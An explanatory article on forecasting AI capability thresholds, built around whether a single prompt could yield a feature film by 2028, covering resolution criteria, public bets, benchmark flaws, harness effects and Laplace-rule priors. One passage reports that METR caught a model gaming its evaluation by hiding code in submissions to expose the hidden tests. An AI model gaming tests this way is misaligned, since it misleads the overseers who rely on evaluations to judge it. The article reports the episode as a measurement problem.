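# Forecasting when generative AI will reach a capability threshold, and weighing companies' timeline claims

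## What is being forecast, and why the evidence is thin

Forecasting AI capabilities means estimating when artificial intelligence systems will be able to do a particular thing, and how certain that estimate is. Policymakers, investors and the heads of AI laboratories all plan around such estimates. The best-known ones concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people do. Others concern a single task for generative AI, the models that produce text, images or video on request. One example is whether a model will be able to produce a feature-length film from a single written prompt by the end of 2028. This question is a useful test case because it involves almost all the difficulties of forecasting AI capabilities.

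### Text models and video models

A text model, or large language model, is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The model produces an essay, computer code or a screenplay by predicting one token at a time and adding each to its input. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document for a model released in 2023, describes a further stage in which people judge the model's outputs and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. Most of the model's ability seems to come from the prediction stage. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the versions before and after the human-feedback stage did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions.

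A video model generates a video from a written description. *Bridging Text and Video Generation* (2025) surveys the field's development from adversarial networks, which pit a generator against a second network trained to detect its fakes, to diffusion models, which produce sharper and steadier clips. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a clip that fits the description remains. Many current systems do this with a transformer, a network design also used in language models, to compare every piece of the clip with every other piece.

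That comparison takes a lot of computation because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the video's length. A 90-minute film is 540 times as long as a ten-second clip and would need roughly 290,000 times as many. According to *Vorch-Director* (2026), a paper on long video, a single pass of this kind cannot produce videos that last minutes, so developers instead generate a video in chunks, each conditioned on what came before. Small errors then accumulate, and faces and backgrounds drift as the video gets longer. Training also limits length, because developers train the leading models only up to a fixed maximum, according to *UltraViCo* (2025).

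Software around the model may get past these limits before the model itself does. In September 2026, Google Research's *Automating coherent long-form video generation* presented a system of cooperating AI agents that produces long video narratives without step-by-step human direction. The company says the system overcomes the drift. Such a system could make a film from one prompt through thousands of separate calls to a video model.

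### Thresholds and the five dates behind an announcement

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability that a system either has or has not reached, such as scoring in the top tenth of candidates on a bar exam or producing a film from a prompt. AI companies' safety frameworks use the phrase more narrowly, for levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards. In both senses, the yes-or-no form hides how unevenly abilities arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, points out that a system can write code like an expert and fail at elementary physical reasoning.

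When a threshold counts as reached depends heavily on how it is defined, as two films show. In August 2026 the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, in *价值350万的“提示词”开源了，揭秘全球首部全AI生成的电影长片*, described the 95-minute *Hell Grind* as the world's first feature generated entirely by AI. In December CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* described *Gods Don't Give Gifts* in much the same way. The studio behind *Hell Grind* had shown it in May at an industry event alongside the Cannes festival, whereas *Gods Don't Give Gifts* opened in American cinemas on 4 December. "Fully AI" also meant different things, since living actors voiced the second film.

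News reports about models mix up at least five dates: when a developer finishes training a model, when it demonstrates the model in public, when it lets selected people such as testers or business partners use it, when it opens the model to everyone, and when someone outside the company measures whether the model is past the threshold. These events can be months apart and need not happen in that order.

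GPT-4 is a well-documented case of selected people having a model long before the public did. It finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's system card, and that month the company began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, to look for flaws. OpenAI released the model to the public on 14 March 2023, about seven months later. In the announcement, quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, OpenAI wrote that it had spent six months "iteratively aligning" the model, meaning work on its factual accuracy and its refusals.

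Outside testing of GPT-4 was limited. Before the release, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and concluded that it probably could not yet. The widely reported exam results came from OpenAI itself, which scored GPT-4 at about the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, at about the 10th. According to the release page, *GPT-4*, OpenAI used recent public exams and practice exams that it had bought. Someone asked in December 2022 whether any AI system could do this well on a bar exam would have found no public evidence that one could, but would very likely have been wrong to answer no.

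So a forecast has to specify which event it is dating. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability exists somewhere, products put it to use, and society changes measurably as a result. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its first adoption, but software spreads much faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. The film question has the same ambiguity. The rules of Manifold's play-money market *will an AI be able to generate a full high-quality movie* accept a system that the public cannot use, "as long as it's confirmed to exist", so a forecast of when a product will be released would answer a different question.

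### Probability, median and interval

That market stood at 26% in April 2026. A forecast like this means that, of 100 unrelated events the same forecaster puts at 26%, about 26 should happen. Whether or not the film appears, that one outcome is weak evidence of whether the forecast was good.

Forecasts of a date spread the probability over many years. Manifold's market *will an AI-generated movie become the first major box office success* is a convenient example for the arithmetic, but it had only four traders, too few for its forecast to count as evidence.

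| Years | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2027 | 11% | 11% |
| 2028–2030 | 9% | 20% |
| 2031–2035 | 30% | 50% |
| 2036–2040 | 20% | 70% |
| 2041–2045 | 20% | 90% |
| 2046–2050 | 12% | 102% |

The probabilities add up to 102% because of rounding. The median is the date when the running total reaches half, which here is the end of 2035. The traders think the event is as likely as not to have happened by then. An interval is a span of years that contains a stated share of the probability. The years from 2028 to 2045 contain 79 of the 102 points, a little under 80%, with roughly a one in nine chance on either side.

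The same table gives the probability of success by any deadline. If the 9% for 2028–2030 is spread evenly over the three years, the chance of success by the end of 2028 is about 14%. The same forecast has a median in the mid-2030s, so headlines that each report only one of these figures could seem to describe opposing views.

The page displays a single date, 3 February 2037, which matches the average of the ranges weighted by their probabilities. A reader could easily mistake it for the median, which is more than a year earlier. The ranges also exclude "never" and "after 2050". A trader who thought there was a 30% chance of no such success by 2050, and otherwise agreed with the table, would have a median of 2041 rather than 2035. Published medians for AI milestones often depend on a similar unstated condition, which is worth checking for before comparing two of them.

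### Four sources of thin evidence

The arithmetic is easy, but good inputs are hard to find, partly because there are so few past cases. Weather forecasters find out every day whether yesterday's forecast was right, but nobody has a comparable record of settled AGI forecasts to learn from, as Sarma and colleagues observe (language models drafted most of their text, and the researchers checked its citations). They cite an older analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts could not be distinguished from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had already failed. Forecasters also tended to place AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they were asked, though that finding rests on limited data.

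The closest cases for the film question are all from 2026, and none is a clean precedent. 爱范儿 reports that *Hell Grind* took 15 people, 115,451 asset files and about $500,000, most of it spent on computing for the video. Generating the video took 14 days once the preparatory work was done. According to *První celovečerní AI film v amerických kinech*, a report by the Czech broadcaster ČT24, AI made the images for *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, while people wrote the script and directed, edited and scored the film. The report also cites the film site IndieWire's view that the result plainly goes beyond what a computer can do from a single prompt.

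The closest case to the question is a hobbyist's project. *Can an LLM make a feature length movie on its own*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to have language models make the film with a Google video model that returns clips of 4 to 12 seconds. At the listed price, the finished film of about 108 minutes would have cost $645.40, or $5,146.10 including the discarded footage, which ran about seven times as long as the footage kept. The hobbyist still judged video generators "pretty bad". Money is therefore not the obstacle to making a film of this quality, but it is unclear whether anyone would accept the quality.

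The benchmarks researchers use to track progress, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, also become less useful over time. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, was released in 2020 as a hard test of expert knowledge. GPT-3 scored about 43% on it, against roughly 90% for human experts, and by 2023 GPT-4 had scored 86.4%. Later models clustered in the high 80s, so the test no longer distinguished between them. Sarma and colleagues say that leading benchmarks often reach this state within two years of release, and that test questions leak into training data. In one check, GPT-4 could supply a missing answer option 57% of the time, which suggests the questions may have been in its training data.

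Video is also hard to forecast because quality is a matter of taste. Reviewers at 爱范儿 watched *Hell Grind* and found everything a film ought to have, while other viewers wrote on social media that if films were going to look like this, cinema was dead. A forecaster who predicts a "good" film has no fixed standard to measure it against, and viewers will probably expect more as the clips improve.

Developers also keep many of the facts private. OpenAI declined to publish GPT-4's size, training data, computing power or training method, citing competition and safety. Shortly after the training run began, its researchers accurately predicted the model's final error rate at next-word prediction on a body of code held out of training. They did this by fitting a curve, L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the error and C the computing power, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing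 power. They also forecast its pass rate on most of a set of programming problems. Those forecasts were good but less consistent, since GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group, and the company acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. Private data considerably reduces a forecast's uncertainty but does not remove it, and outsiders had neither the data nor the forecasts before the release.

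Finally, many of the best-informed forecasters benefit when people believe their forecasts. In Scientific American's *AI Video Streaming Is Coming. Will It Be Watchable?*, the researcher Tianwei Yin expected systems to generate five minutes of video efficiently by the following year and an hour not long after. Yin co-developed one of the methods for longer video, so he has better grounds than most for an opinion, but he also works for an AI image-editing start-up. The same article cites Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, which sells video models, on the possibility that high school students will make feature-length AI films in the coming years. Their forecasts may turn out right, but both men work for companies that do better if customers and investors expect rapid progress.

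The same interest affects measurements. Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 for conversational style and submitted it to a public leaderboard, but released a different version. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The contributing mathematicians learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a new model's performance. Sarma and colleagues, who describe both episodes, also report that third-party tests often give substantially lower scores than developers' own tests.

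A company's stake in a timeline claim is a reason to give the claim less weight, but not to believe the opposite. RAND researchers rate capital investment among the more reliable signs of what the industry expects, because investors lose money when they are wrong, though they add that bubbles happen. Optimistic forecasts can also help bring about what they predict by attracting money and talent.

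Evidence of this kind can still support a forecast if the forecaster works in order. The forecaster first writes the threshold down as rules that a stranger could apply. Next, they take a starting probability from the closest past cases, adjust it for measured trends and compare it with other people's forecasts. They then consider companies' announced dates, reasons for delay and claims that a leap is near. Finally, they combine all this into one number, revise it as news arrives and record how their forecasts turn out. For the film, the rules have to come first because "a single prompt", "feature-length" and "film" can each be read in ways that would change the answer.

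## Writing a threshold that can be judged reached

Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether a forecast event has happened. Without them, two people who agree on every fact about a model can still disagree about whether it makes "good video", and nobody can score a forecast that uses that phrase. In June 2026 AI Digest, a site that collects crowd forecasts, listed a 51% chance that "AI generates a high-quality novel from a prompt". The label doesn't specify whether the novel has to impress critics or only stay coherent for 300 pages, and a sensible forecaster would give the two versions very different probabilities.

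Even a numerical score depends on more than the model. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audits the public evidence behind AI forecasts and writes a test result roughly as Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε. θ is the model's underlying ability, p is how testers prompt and run it, r is the computing budget, j is the judge and ε is chance error. The function h also changes with the benchmark and its version. A tester who changes p, r or j can move Y while θ stays the same, so a threshold has to specify all of them in advance, along with a date.

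Phrases such as "human-level" also leave open which humans are meant. Costa recommends stating who the human participants are and how expert they are, giving them the same tools and time as the model, and measuring them more than once. "Human-level writing" might then become the question of whether, by a set date, readers who do not know the source will choose a model's short stories over stories published in magazines at least half the time. Using stories by first-year students instead would lower the threshold a good deal, but "human-level writing" could describe either version.

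### The film question, clause by clause

For the film, one question can hold most of the rules:

> By 31 December 2028, will a publicly usable system turn one text prompt, without human editing, into a film of at least 80 minutes that viewers rate no worse than a matched set of released films when they aren't told which films are AI-generated?

"Publicly usable" means that an outsider can run the system and see what it produces. The Manifold market also accepts private systems, so its outcome could depend on a company's judgement of its own milestone. The forecasting company FutureSearch tightened the wording in its own version, *will an AI be able to generate a full high-quality movie*, by requiring evidence such as a credible demonstration or a research publication, but an announcement by a major laboratory or studio would still be enough. The drawback of requiring public use is that the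 answer would be no even if a laboratory had a working private system throughout the second half of 2028.

The question sets no price limit. Manifold's *In 2030, which of the following prompts will an AI be able to accurately follow* requires a system that costs less than roughly $100 per film. The hobbyist's film described earlier would have failed that test at $645, even without its discarded footage. A limit that low would make the forecast largely about the price of computing.

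"One text prompt" needs a maximum length, since a user could otherwise paste in a finished screenplay. Forecasters treat making a film from a script as a much easier task. AI Digest listed a 78% chance of a high-quality film made from a script, apparently by January 2028, while Manifold gave a 26% chance in April for one made from a prompt. A stricter Manifold question on completely AI-made films limits the prompt to 2,048 characters, about 350 words, and the film question can use the same limit. One trader in the main market proposed a good test of whether a system works from one prompt. A person who can make one film with 20 seconds of prompting should be able to make 1,000 with 20,000 seconds.

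The minimum of 80 minutes keeps out short films and long trailers. FutureSearch uses 90 minutes, and Manifold's main market gives only an example, a 120-minute crossover of *Star Trek* and *Star Wars*. The length clause matters in practice. In *Can an LLM make a feature length movie on its own*, the hobbyist asked Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, for a feature-length adaptation of a novel, and the model's first storyboard ran 49 minutes. A second model reviewed the storyboard and found nothing wrong with the length.

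"Without human editing" forbids people to cut, reorder or choose between clips, but allows software to do so. A trader asked on Manifold whether a film would count if an AI coding agent had scripted and edited it, and the main market's rules don't cover this case. Such a film would count under the film question. The hobbyist's film would not, because the hobbyist typically wrote about 400 lines of corrections after watching each cut. The stricter Manifold question also rules out a person stitching scenes together or picking the best next one. Manifold's box-office question instead requires AI to create at least 99% of the script, dialogue and core creative content, but nobody has a unit for counting narrative choices.

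The hardest clause to write is the one on quality. Manifold's main market requires something "more or less comparable to a big-budget studio film" but also accepts a film that is "pretty good". A trader with a large bet against it wrote on Astral Codex Ten that they were relying on Scott Alexander, who writes the blog and created the market, to read "high quality" and "to a prompt" honestly. Manifold's *In 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full low-quality movie* lowers the standard to *The Room*, a notoriously bad film that other people can at least watch for comparison. That market stood at 68% in September 2024.

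A matched set of films falls between these levels. It could be drawn at random from features in the same genre that were released commercially in the previous five years, so that neither a classic nor *The Room* sets the standard alone. Viewers would rate the AI film and the released ones without knowing which was which.

"No worse" needs a margin as well. If viewers mark films out of ten with a standard deviation of two points, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the averages is about 1.2 points with 20 viewers in each group and about 0.4 with 200. If the AI film failed only when viewers significantly preferred the released films, a developer could pass by recruiting few viewers, because small groups rarely produce significant results. A better rule allows the AI film to score at most half a point lower and requires the whole 95% interval for the difference to lie above that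 limit. Two hundred viewers per group would be about enough if the films were equally good, although differences between the released films would add uncertainty.

A forecaster who judges their own questions can avoid some of this work but not all of it. In January 2026 the blog Planned Obsolescence gave an 80% chance that, within the year, AI would turn one paragraph into a four-minute video with two characters and a somewhat coherent plot. It gave a 20% chance to a harder version, a film of more than ten minutes that the blogger could not easily tell from festival shorts. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviewed these forecasts in August with the help of two AI models. One model at first considered the easier threshold reached, but the best examples the two could find were simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. A forecast about publishing in a top mathematics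 journal also became ambiguous, because AI agents had solved open problems but critics doubted that the agents could explain the results well enough to write the paper.

### Scott Alexander's bet on image generation

An earlier bet by Alexander had much more precise terms than his film market, and people still argued about the result. In 2022 OpenAI's image model DALL-E 2 could usually draw everything a complicated prompt mentioned, but it often combined the parts wrongly. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it would put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that by June 2025 image models would master compositionality, the skill of combining the parts correctly.

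Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* sets out the terms of the bet. On 1 June 2025, Alexander and his opponent would give five prompts to the best available model, which Alexander would choose, and generate ten images for each. The prompts included a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail, and a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five prompts, one of the ten images was correct "in every particular". If the two disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

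Allowing ten attempts per prompt makes the bet's test much easier than it sounds. A model that draws a scene correctly one time in five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.8¹⁰). With the same success rate on all five prompts, it would pass the test about 99% of the time. A film-maker who may generate ten films and submit the best has the same advantage, so the film question should count only the first film that the system returns.

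In September 2022, three months into the three-year bet, Alexander claimed victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He gave Google's Imagen model three out of five, for the cat, the llama and the basketball. Imagen refused to draw people, so Alexander had replaced the humans in the prompts with robots. He accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer because the substitution had made the farmer harder to draw.

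Readers objected, and the data-labelling company Surge AI asked ten of its raters to judge the images. Only the cat prompt clearly passed, with nine of the ten accepting the best image. They split five to five on the llama, partly because some saw a globe where the bell should have been. None thought any of the robots looked like a farmer, and most of the basketballs looked orange. The company also asked people to guess the prompt from the picture, and none of the sample guesses it published for the llama put the bell on the tail. Twenty raters then compared Imagen with DALL-E 2 without knowing which was which, and on two of the five prompts they preferred DALL-E 2, which Alexander had scored at zero. Surge AI concluded that "the bet should remain on", and Alexander agreed to wait.

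Other forecasters then wrongly predicted how the dispute would be settled. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether a model would win by the end of 2023 to the satisfaction of Edwin Chen of Surge AI. The community forecast, from 85 forecasters, was 90%. When Chen's team tested DALL-E 3 and Midjourney in January 2024, DALL-E 3 did better but passed only the cat and farmer prompts, so the question resolved No. The forecasters may have judged the pace of progress fairly well but misjudged how strict Chen would be about details such as the llama's tail.

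Judges still disagreed late in the bet. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a LessWrong post, scored Google's newer model four out of five, while Alexander scored what seem to be the same pictures three out of five. On 1 June 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first attempt, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. Even then, Gwern had to decide that the ball counted as red although the whole picture had a yellow tint. Depending on the judge, a model had met the same written terms in September 2022, December 2024 or June 2025.

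In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, accepted that Alexander had won the bet but disputed what the win showed. He objected that the prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them or on similar pictures. When he asked GPT-4o for a new scene that included a one-armed person and a three-headed bear, it failed four times in a row. Alexander also reported that the model failed on a harder prompt of his own. The five prompts showed substantial progress, but not mastery. For the film question, somebody outside the company should write the prompt after the system is released, so that nobody can train on it.

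### The Marcus–Brundage bet

Marcus has his own, larger bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI systems can do eight of them by the end of 2027. Some are everyday tasks, such as following the plot of a new film. Others are to write legal briefs without inventing cases and to write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The hardest are to write Pulitzer-calibre books and Oscar-calibre screenplays and to make Nobel-calibre discoveries.

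If Brundage loses the bet, he will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses, and if he wins, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. At those odds Brundage would need to be about 91% confident to break even (20,000 ÷ 22,000). The bet is much weaker evidence of his confidence than the odds suggest, because both men have promised to donate their own sum whatever happens, and the result only decides who picks the charity. In January 2025 the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance.

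Some of the terms are unusually careful. They allow about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task, and they bar Brundage from relying on ten completely separate systems. Other terms leave a great deal to the judges. A task counts if it is technically feasible, even if nobody has built a system to do it, so the judges may have to estimate what someone could have done. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so to win he needs it to succeed on at least one of the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks. Those three have the vaguest standards, and the panel has "broad discretion" over them.

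The two men have already had to adjust the wording. They added that the biographies and obituaries must match those in the *New York Times* in length and quality. In the mathematics task, AI originally had to turn arbitrary published proofs into a form a computer can check. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, they limited the task to proofs that rest on results already in formal libraries, or that a reader could trace back to such results within N extra pages, with N still to be announced. To succeed, AI must now convert 20 proofs out of 20. The two men described the change as "softening" the task, so it probably helps Brundage.

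Later events have also exposed gaps in the wording. One task is to master the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours. According to Planned Obsolescence, Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours in June 2026, but the game is more than 20 years old and the model may have read guides to it. Whether that is progress on the task depends on how the judges read "new" and "almost any". *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Marcus's forecast that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. That forecast is easier for him to win than the same forecast under the bet's terms, which allow several systems. The coding task raises a more general problem, because a test of a program can only find the bugs that the test's author thought to look for.

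### When a measurement gives more than one answer

Coding benchmarks use such tests, and some of the tests are wrong. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real software projects. For each one, the model receives a description of a fault and must change the code so that the program passes tests the model cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the company found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need, such as a function name that the description never mentioned. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the description left out.

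That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no honest attempt could pass them, the highest honest score would be about 84%, slightly above the best reported result of 80.9%. A forecast that a model would reach 90% would then mostly have been a forecast of cheating or leaked answers. OpenAI also found signs of leaks: GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had considered almost impossible, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce parts of the original fixes from memory.

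Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed", although the institute had earlier estimated an error rate of only 5–10%. OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew its endorsement after finding faults in roughly 30% of that benchmark's tasks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Replacing a benchmark also makes it harder to draw a trend line through successive scores.

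Tests can err in the other direction as well. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, asked four maintainers from three of the software projects to review 296 AI-written solutions without knowing who had written them. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests. They also accepted only 68% of a sample of human solutions that the projects had adopted, so METR scored the models relative to that 68%. The original programmers would have failed a threshold of "the maintainers accept 90% of solutions". The film question avoids this mistake by showing the released films to the same viewers.

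Cheating by the model can produce an even wider spread. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes at a stated success rate, here 50%. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. Discarding the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

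A question about whether any model would reach 24 hours would have resolved No under METR's usual method and Yes under the other two. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and used other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Forecasters must decide how to treat cheating before they see the results. In the film question, a system that passes off scenes from an existing film as new should fail, however highly viewers rate the result.

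The software around a model can matter as much as the model. This software, called a harness, manages the model's tools, memory and number of attempts during a test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions, and the score depends on how few actions a player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the foundation that runs the benchmark, gives results for the model under two harnesses at each level of reasoning effort:

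| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and keeps only the notes the model writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed. With those features and no reasoning effort, Astra beat its best score under the Standard harness by 34 points.

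OpenAI had already found the same effect in an older model. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once the model could keep its reasoning and a summary of earlier moves. Under the official harness, it had to work out each game again at every move and could no longer see its oldest moves. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

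The choice of harness also affects comparisons between models. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this comparison. The like-for-like comparison was 62.7% against 7.8%, still a very large gain.

Even "human level" on this benchmark has two possible values. People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored 48%. Astra's 62.7% is above the average tester and well short of a perfect score. (The estimate seems to cover the public games and Astra's result comes from a semi-private set, so the comparison is rough.)

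ARC Prize now publishes results under both harnesses because the Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with its maker's own tools. The film question is closer to the Provider Adapter. A film-making product may include any software that plans scenes, checks clips and calls other models, as long as the public can use the whole system. The testers should enter the prompt and add nothing else.

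## Setting a starting probability from almost no data

No system has yet met the film question's rules, so dividing past successes by past attempts gives a probability of zero. That is too low, because every invention has only failures on record until somebody makes it work. The forecaster needs a way to turn four years of failed attempts into a probability. Statisticians call this starting probability a prior, because the forecaster sets it before looking at more specific evidence, such as how good current video models are.

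### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p, and assumed that before the first sunrise every value of p from 0 to 1 was equally likely. The same reasoning works for a run of failures. If p were 0.5, four failures in a row would happen only one time in 16, but if p were 0.1 they would happen about two times in three. Each failure therefore makes low values of p more likely.

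After n failures, the weight on each value of p is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ. The average of p under those weights, 1/(n + 2), is the chance of success on the next trial. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then dividing successes by attempts, gives the same answer.

The chance of at least one success in the next m trials is one minus the chance that they all fail. The next trial fails with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), the one after that, if that one fails too, with probability (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. When these m fractions are multiplied, everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator, leaving (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one success is therefore m/(n + m + 1).

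If public text-to-video research is four years old and two years remain until the end of 2028, then n = 4 and m = 2, and the film's chance is 2/7, or 29%. Davidson (2021) made the same calculation for AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He counted from the 1956 Dartmouth meeting, which most accounts treat as the birth of AI research. That gave 64 years without AGI by 2020 and 16 more until the end of 2036, so the chance was 16/81, or 20%.

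### Two repairs

The choice of a year as the trial was arbitrary, but it affects the answer. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, Epoch AI, 2022) describes two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of another quiet decade at 2/3. The other counts ten one-year trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. They have the same information but different priors. A uniform prior on the chance of an earthquake per decade implies a 50% chance of one in the first decade, while a uniform prior on the chance per year implies 91%.

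Sevilla and Erdil's fix replaces trials with continuous time. They assume successes arrive at an unknown rate, and look for a prior that stays the same whether the rate is measured per day or per year. Only a prior proportional to 1 divided by the rate has that property. But if there have been no successes, it puts so much weight on rates near zero that the formula gives a zero chance of success. For that case they use Laplace's rule with infinitely short trials. If nothing has happened in T years, the chance of a success in the next t years is then t/(T + t).

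For the film that is 2/6, or 33%, only four points above the yearly figure. The formula also gives an event that has not happened in T years an even chance of happening in the next T. This is absurd early in a field, because one month after research began it would have given even odds of a feature film within another month. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule gives poor guidance when success is likely to take a long time and the record is short.

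Davidson's fix addresses that weakness. Laplace's rule with yearly trials implies that researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in the first year after 1956 and a 91% chance in the first ten. Applied to the film, it implies an 80% chance that some system would have passed by now. Forecasters knew before they had any data on AI that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

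Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the first-trial probability, 1/N, by imagining one success and N − 1 failures before the first trial. After n real failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(N + n), and the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is m/(N − 1 + n + m). Laplace's rule is the case N = 2. With N = 10, the film's chance is 2/(9 + 4 + 2), or 13%.

N − 1 is the number of trials within which the forecaster originally gave success an even chance. With yearly trials, choosing N = 10 means believing at the outset that the film was as likely as not to arrive within nine years. Stated in years, the choice doesn't depend on how long each trial is. Nine years is 108 months, so monthly trials need N = 109, and the probability, 24/(108 + 48 + 24), is again 13%. Laplace's rule with yearly trials initially gives the film even odds of arriving within one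 year.

Davidson's framework also has a setting for how quickly failure should lower the forecaster's estimate, which he calls the number of virtual successes. The formula above uses one. With that setting, a century of failure lowers a starting chance of 1/100 a year to 1/200. With a tenth of a virtual success it would fall to 1/1,100, and with ten, only to 1/110. Davidson found one virtual success the most reasonable, and the setting made little difference to his results within his preferred range of a half to one.

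### What counts as a trial

These calculations treat success as equally likely in every year, although companies may spend far more on video generation in one year than in the year before. As an illustration, suppose that effort doubles annually and the first year took one unit. The four years so far then took 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units, and the next two will take 16 + 32 = 48. Counting each unit as a trial, instead of each year, changes the answer drastically.

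| First-trial probability | Trial | Chance of no film in the first four years | Chance of a film by the end of 2028, given none so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Calendar year | 20% | 29% |
| 1/10 | Calendar year | 69% | 13% |
| 1/2 | Unit of effort | 6% | 75% |
| 1/10 | Unit of effort | 38% | 67% |

Lowering the first-trial probability from 1/2 to 1/10 takes 16 percentage points off the calendar-year figure and 8 off the effort figure. Switching from years to effort has a larger effect, adding 46 points with the 1/2 start and 54 with the 1/10 start, because about three-quarters of all the effort up to the end of 2028 still lies ahead and the failures so far cover only about a quarter of the trials. Davidson found the same thing for AGI. With Laplace's 50% start, his probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 20% when each calendar year was a trial to 71% when each researcher-year was a trial.

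The choice between the two units depends on whether effort has diminishing returns. Counting raw effort assumes that the sixtieth unit is as likely to produce the film as the first. Davidson prefers to count each 1% increase in total effort as a trial, because nobody knows even the order of magnitude of the effort required. In a field that grows at a steady percentage, this gives the same number of trials every year, so calendar years are a good substitute. In the film example, total effort would grow from 15 units to 63, about two doublings in two years, and Laplace's rule would again give about 30%.

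On this view, rapid growth raises the forecast only if it exceeds growth in the fields that supplied the first-trial probability. Davidson assumed that the number of AI researchers grows by 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole, and his central estimate for AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 8%. When he instead counted increases in the computing power used for the largest training run, his estimate was 15%, partly because he also gave weight to a much later start date.

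### Which past cases to count

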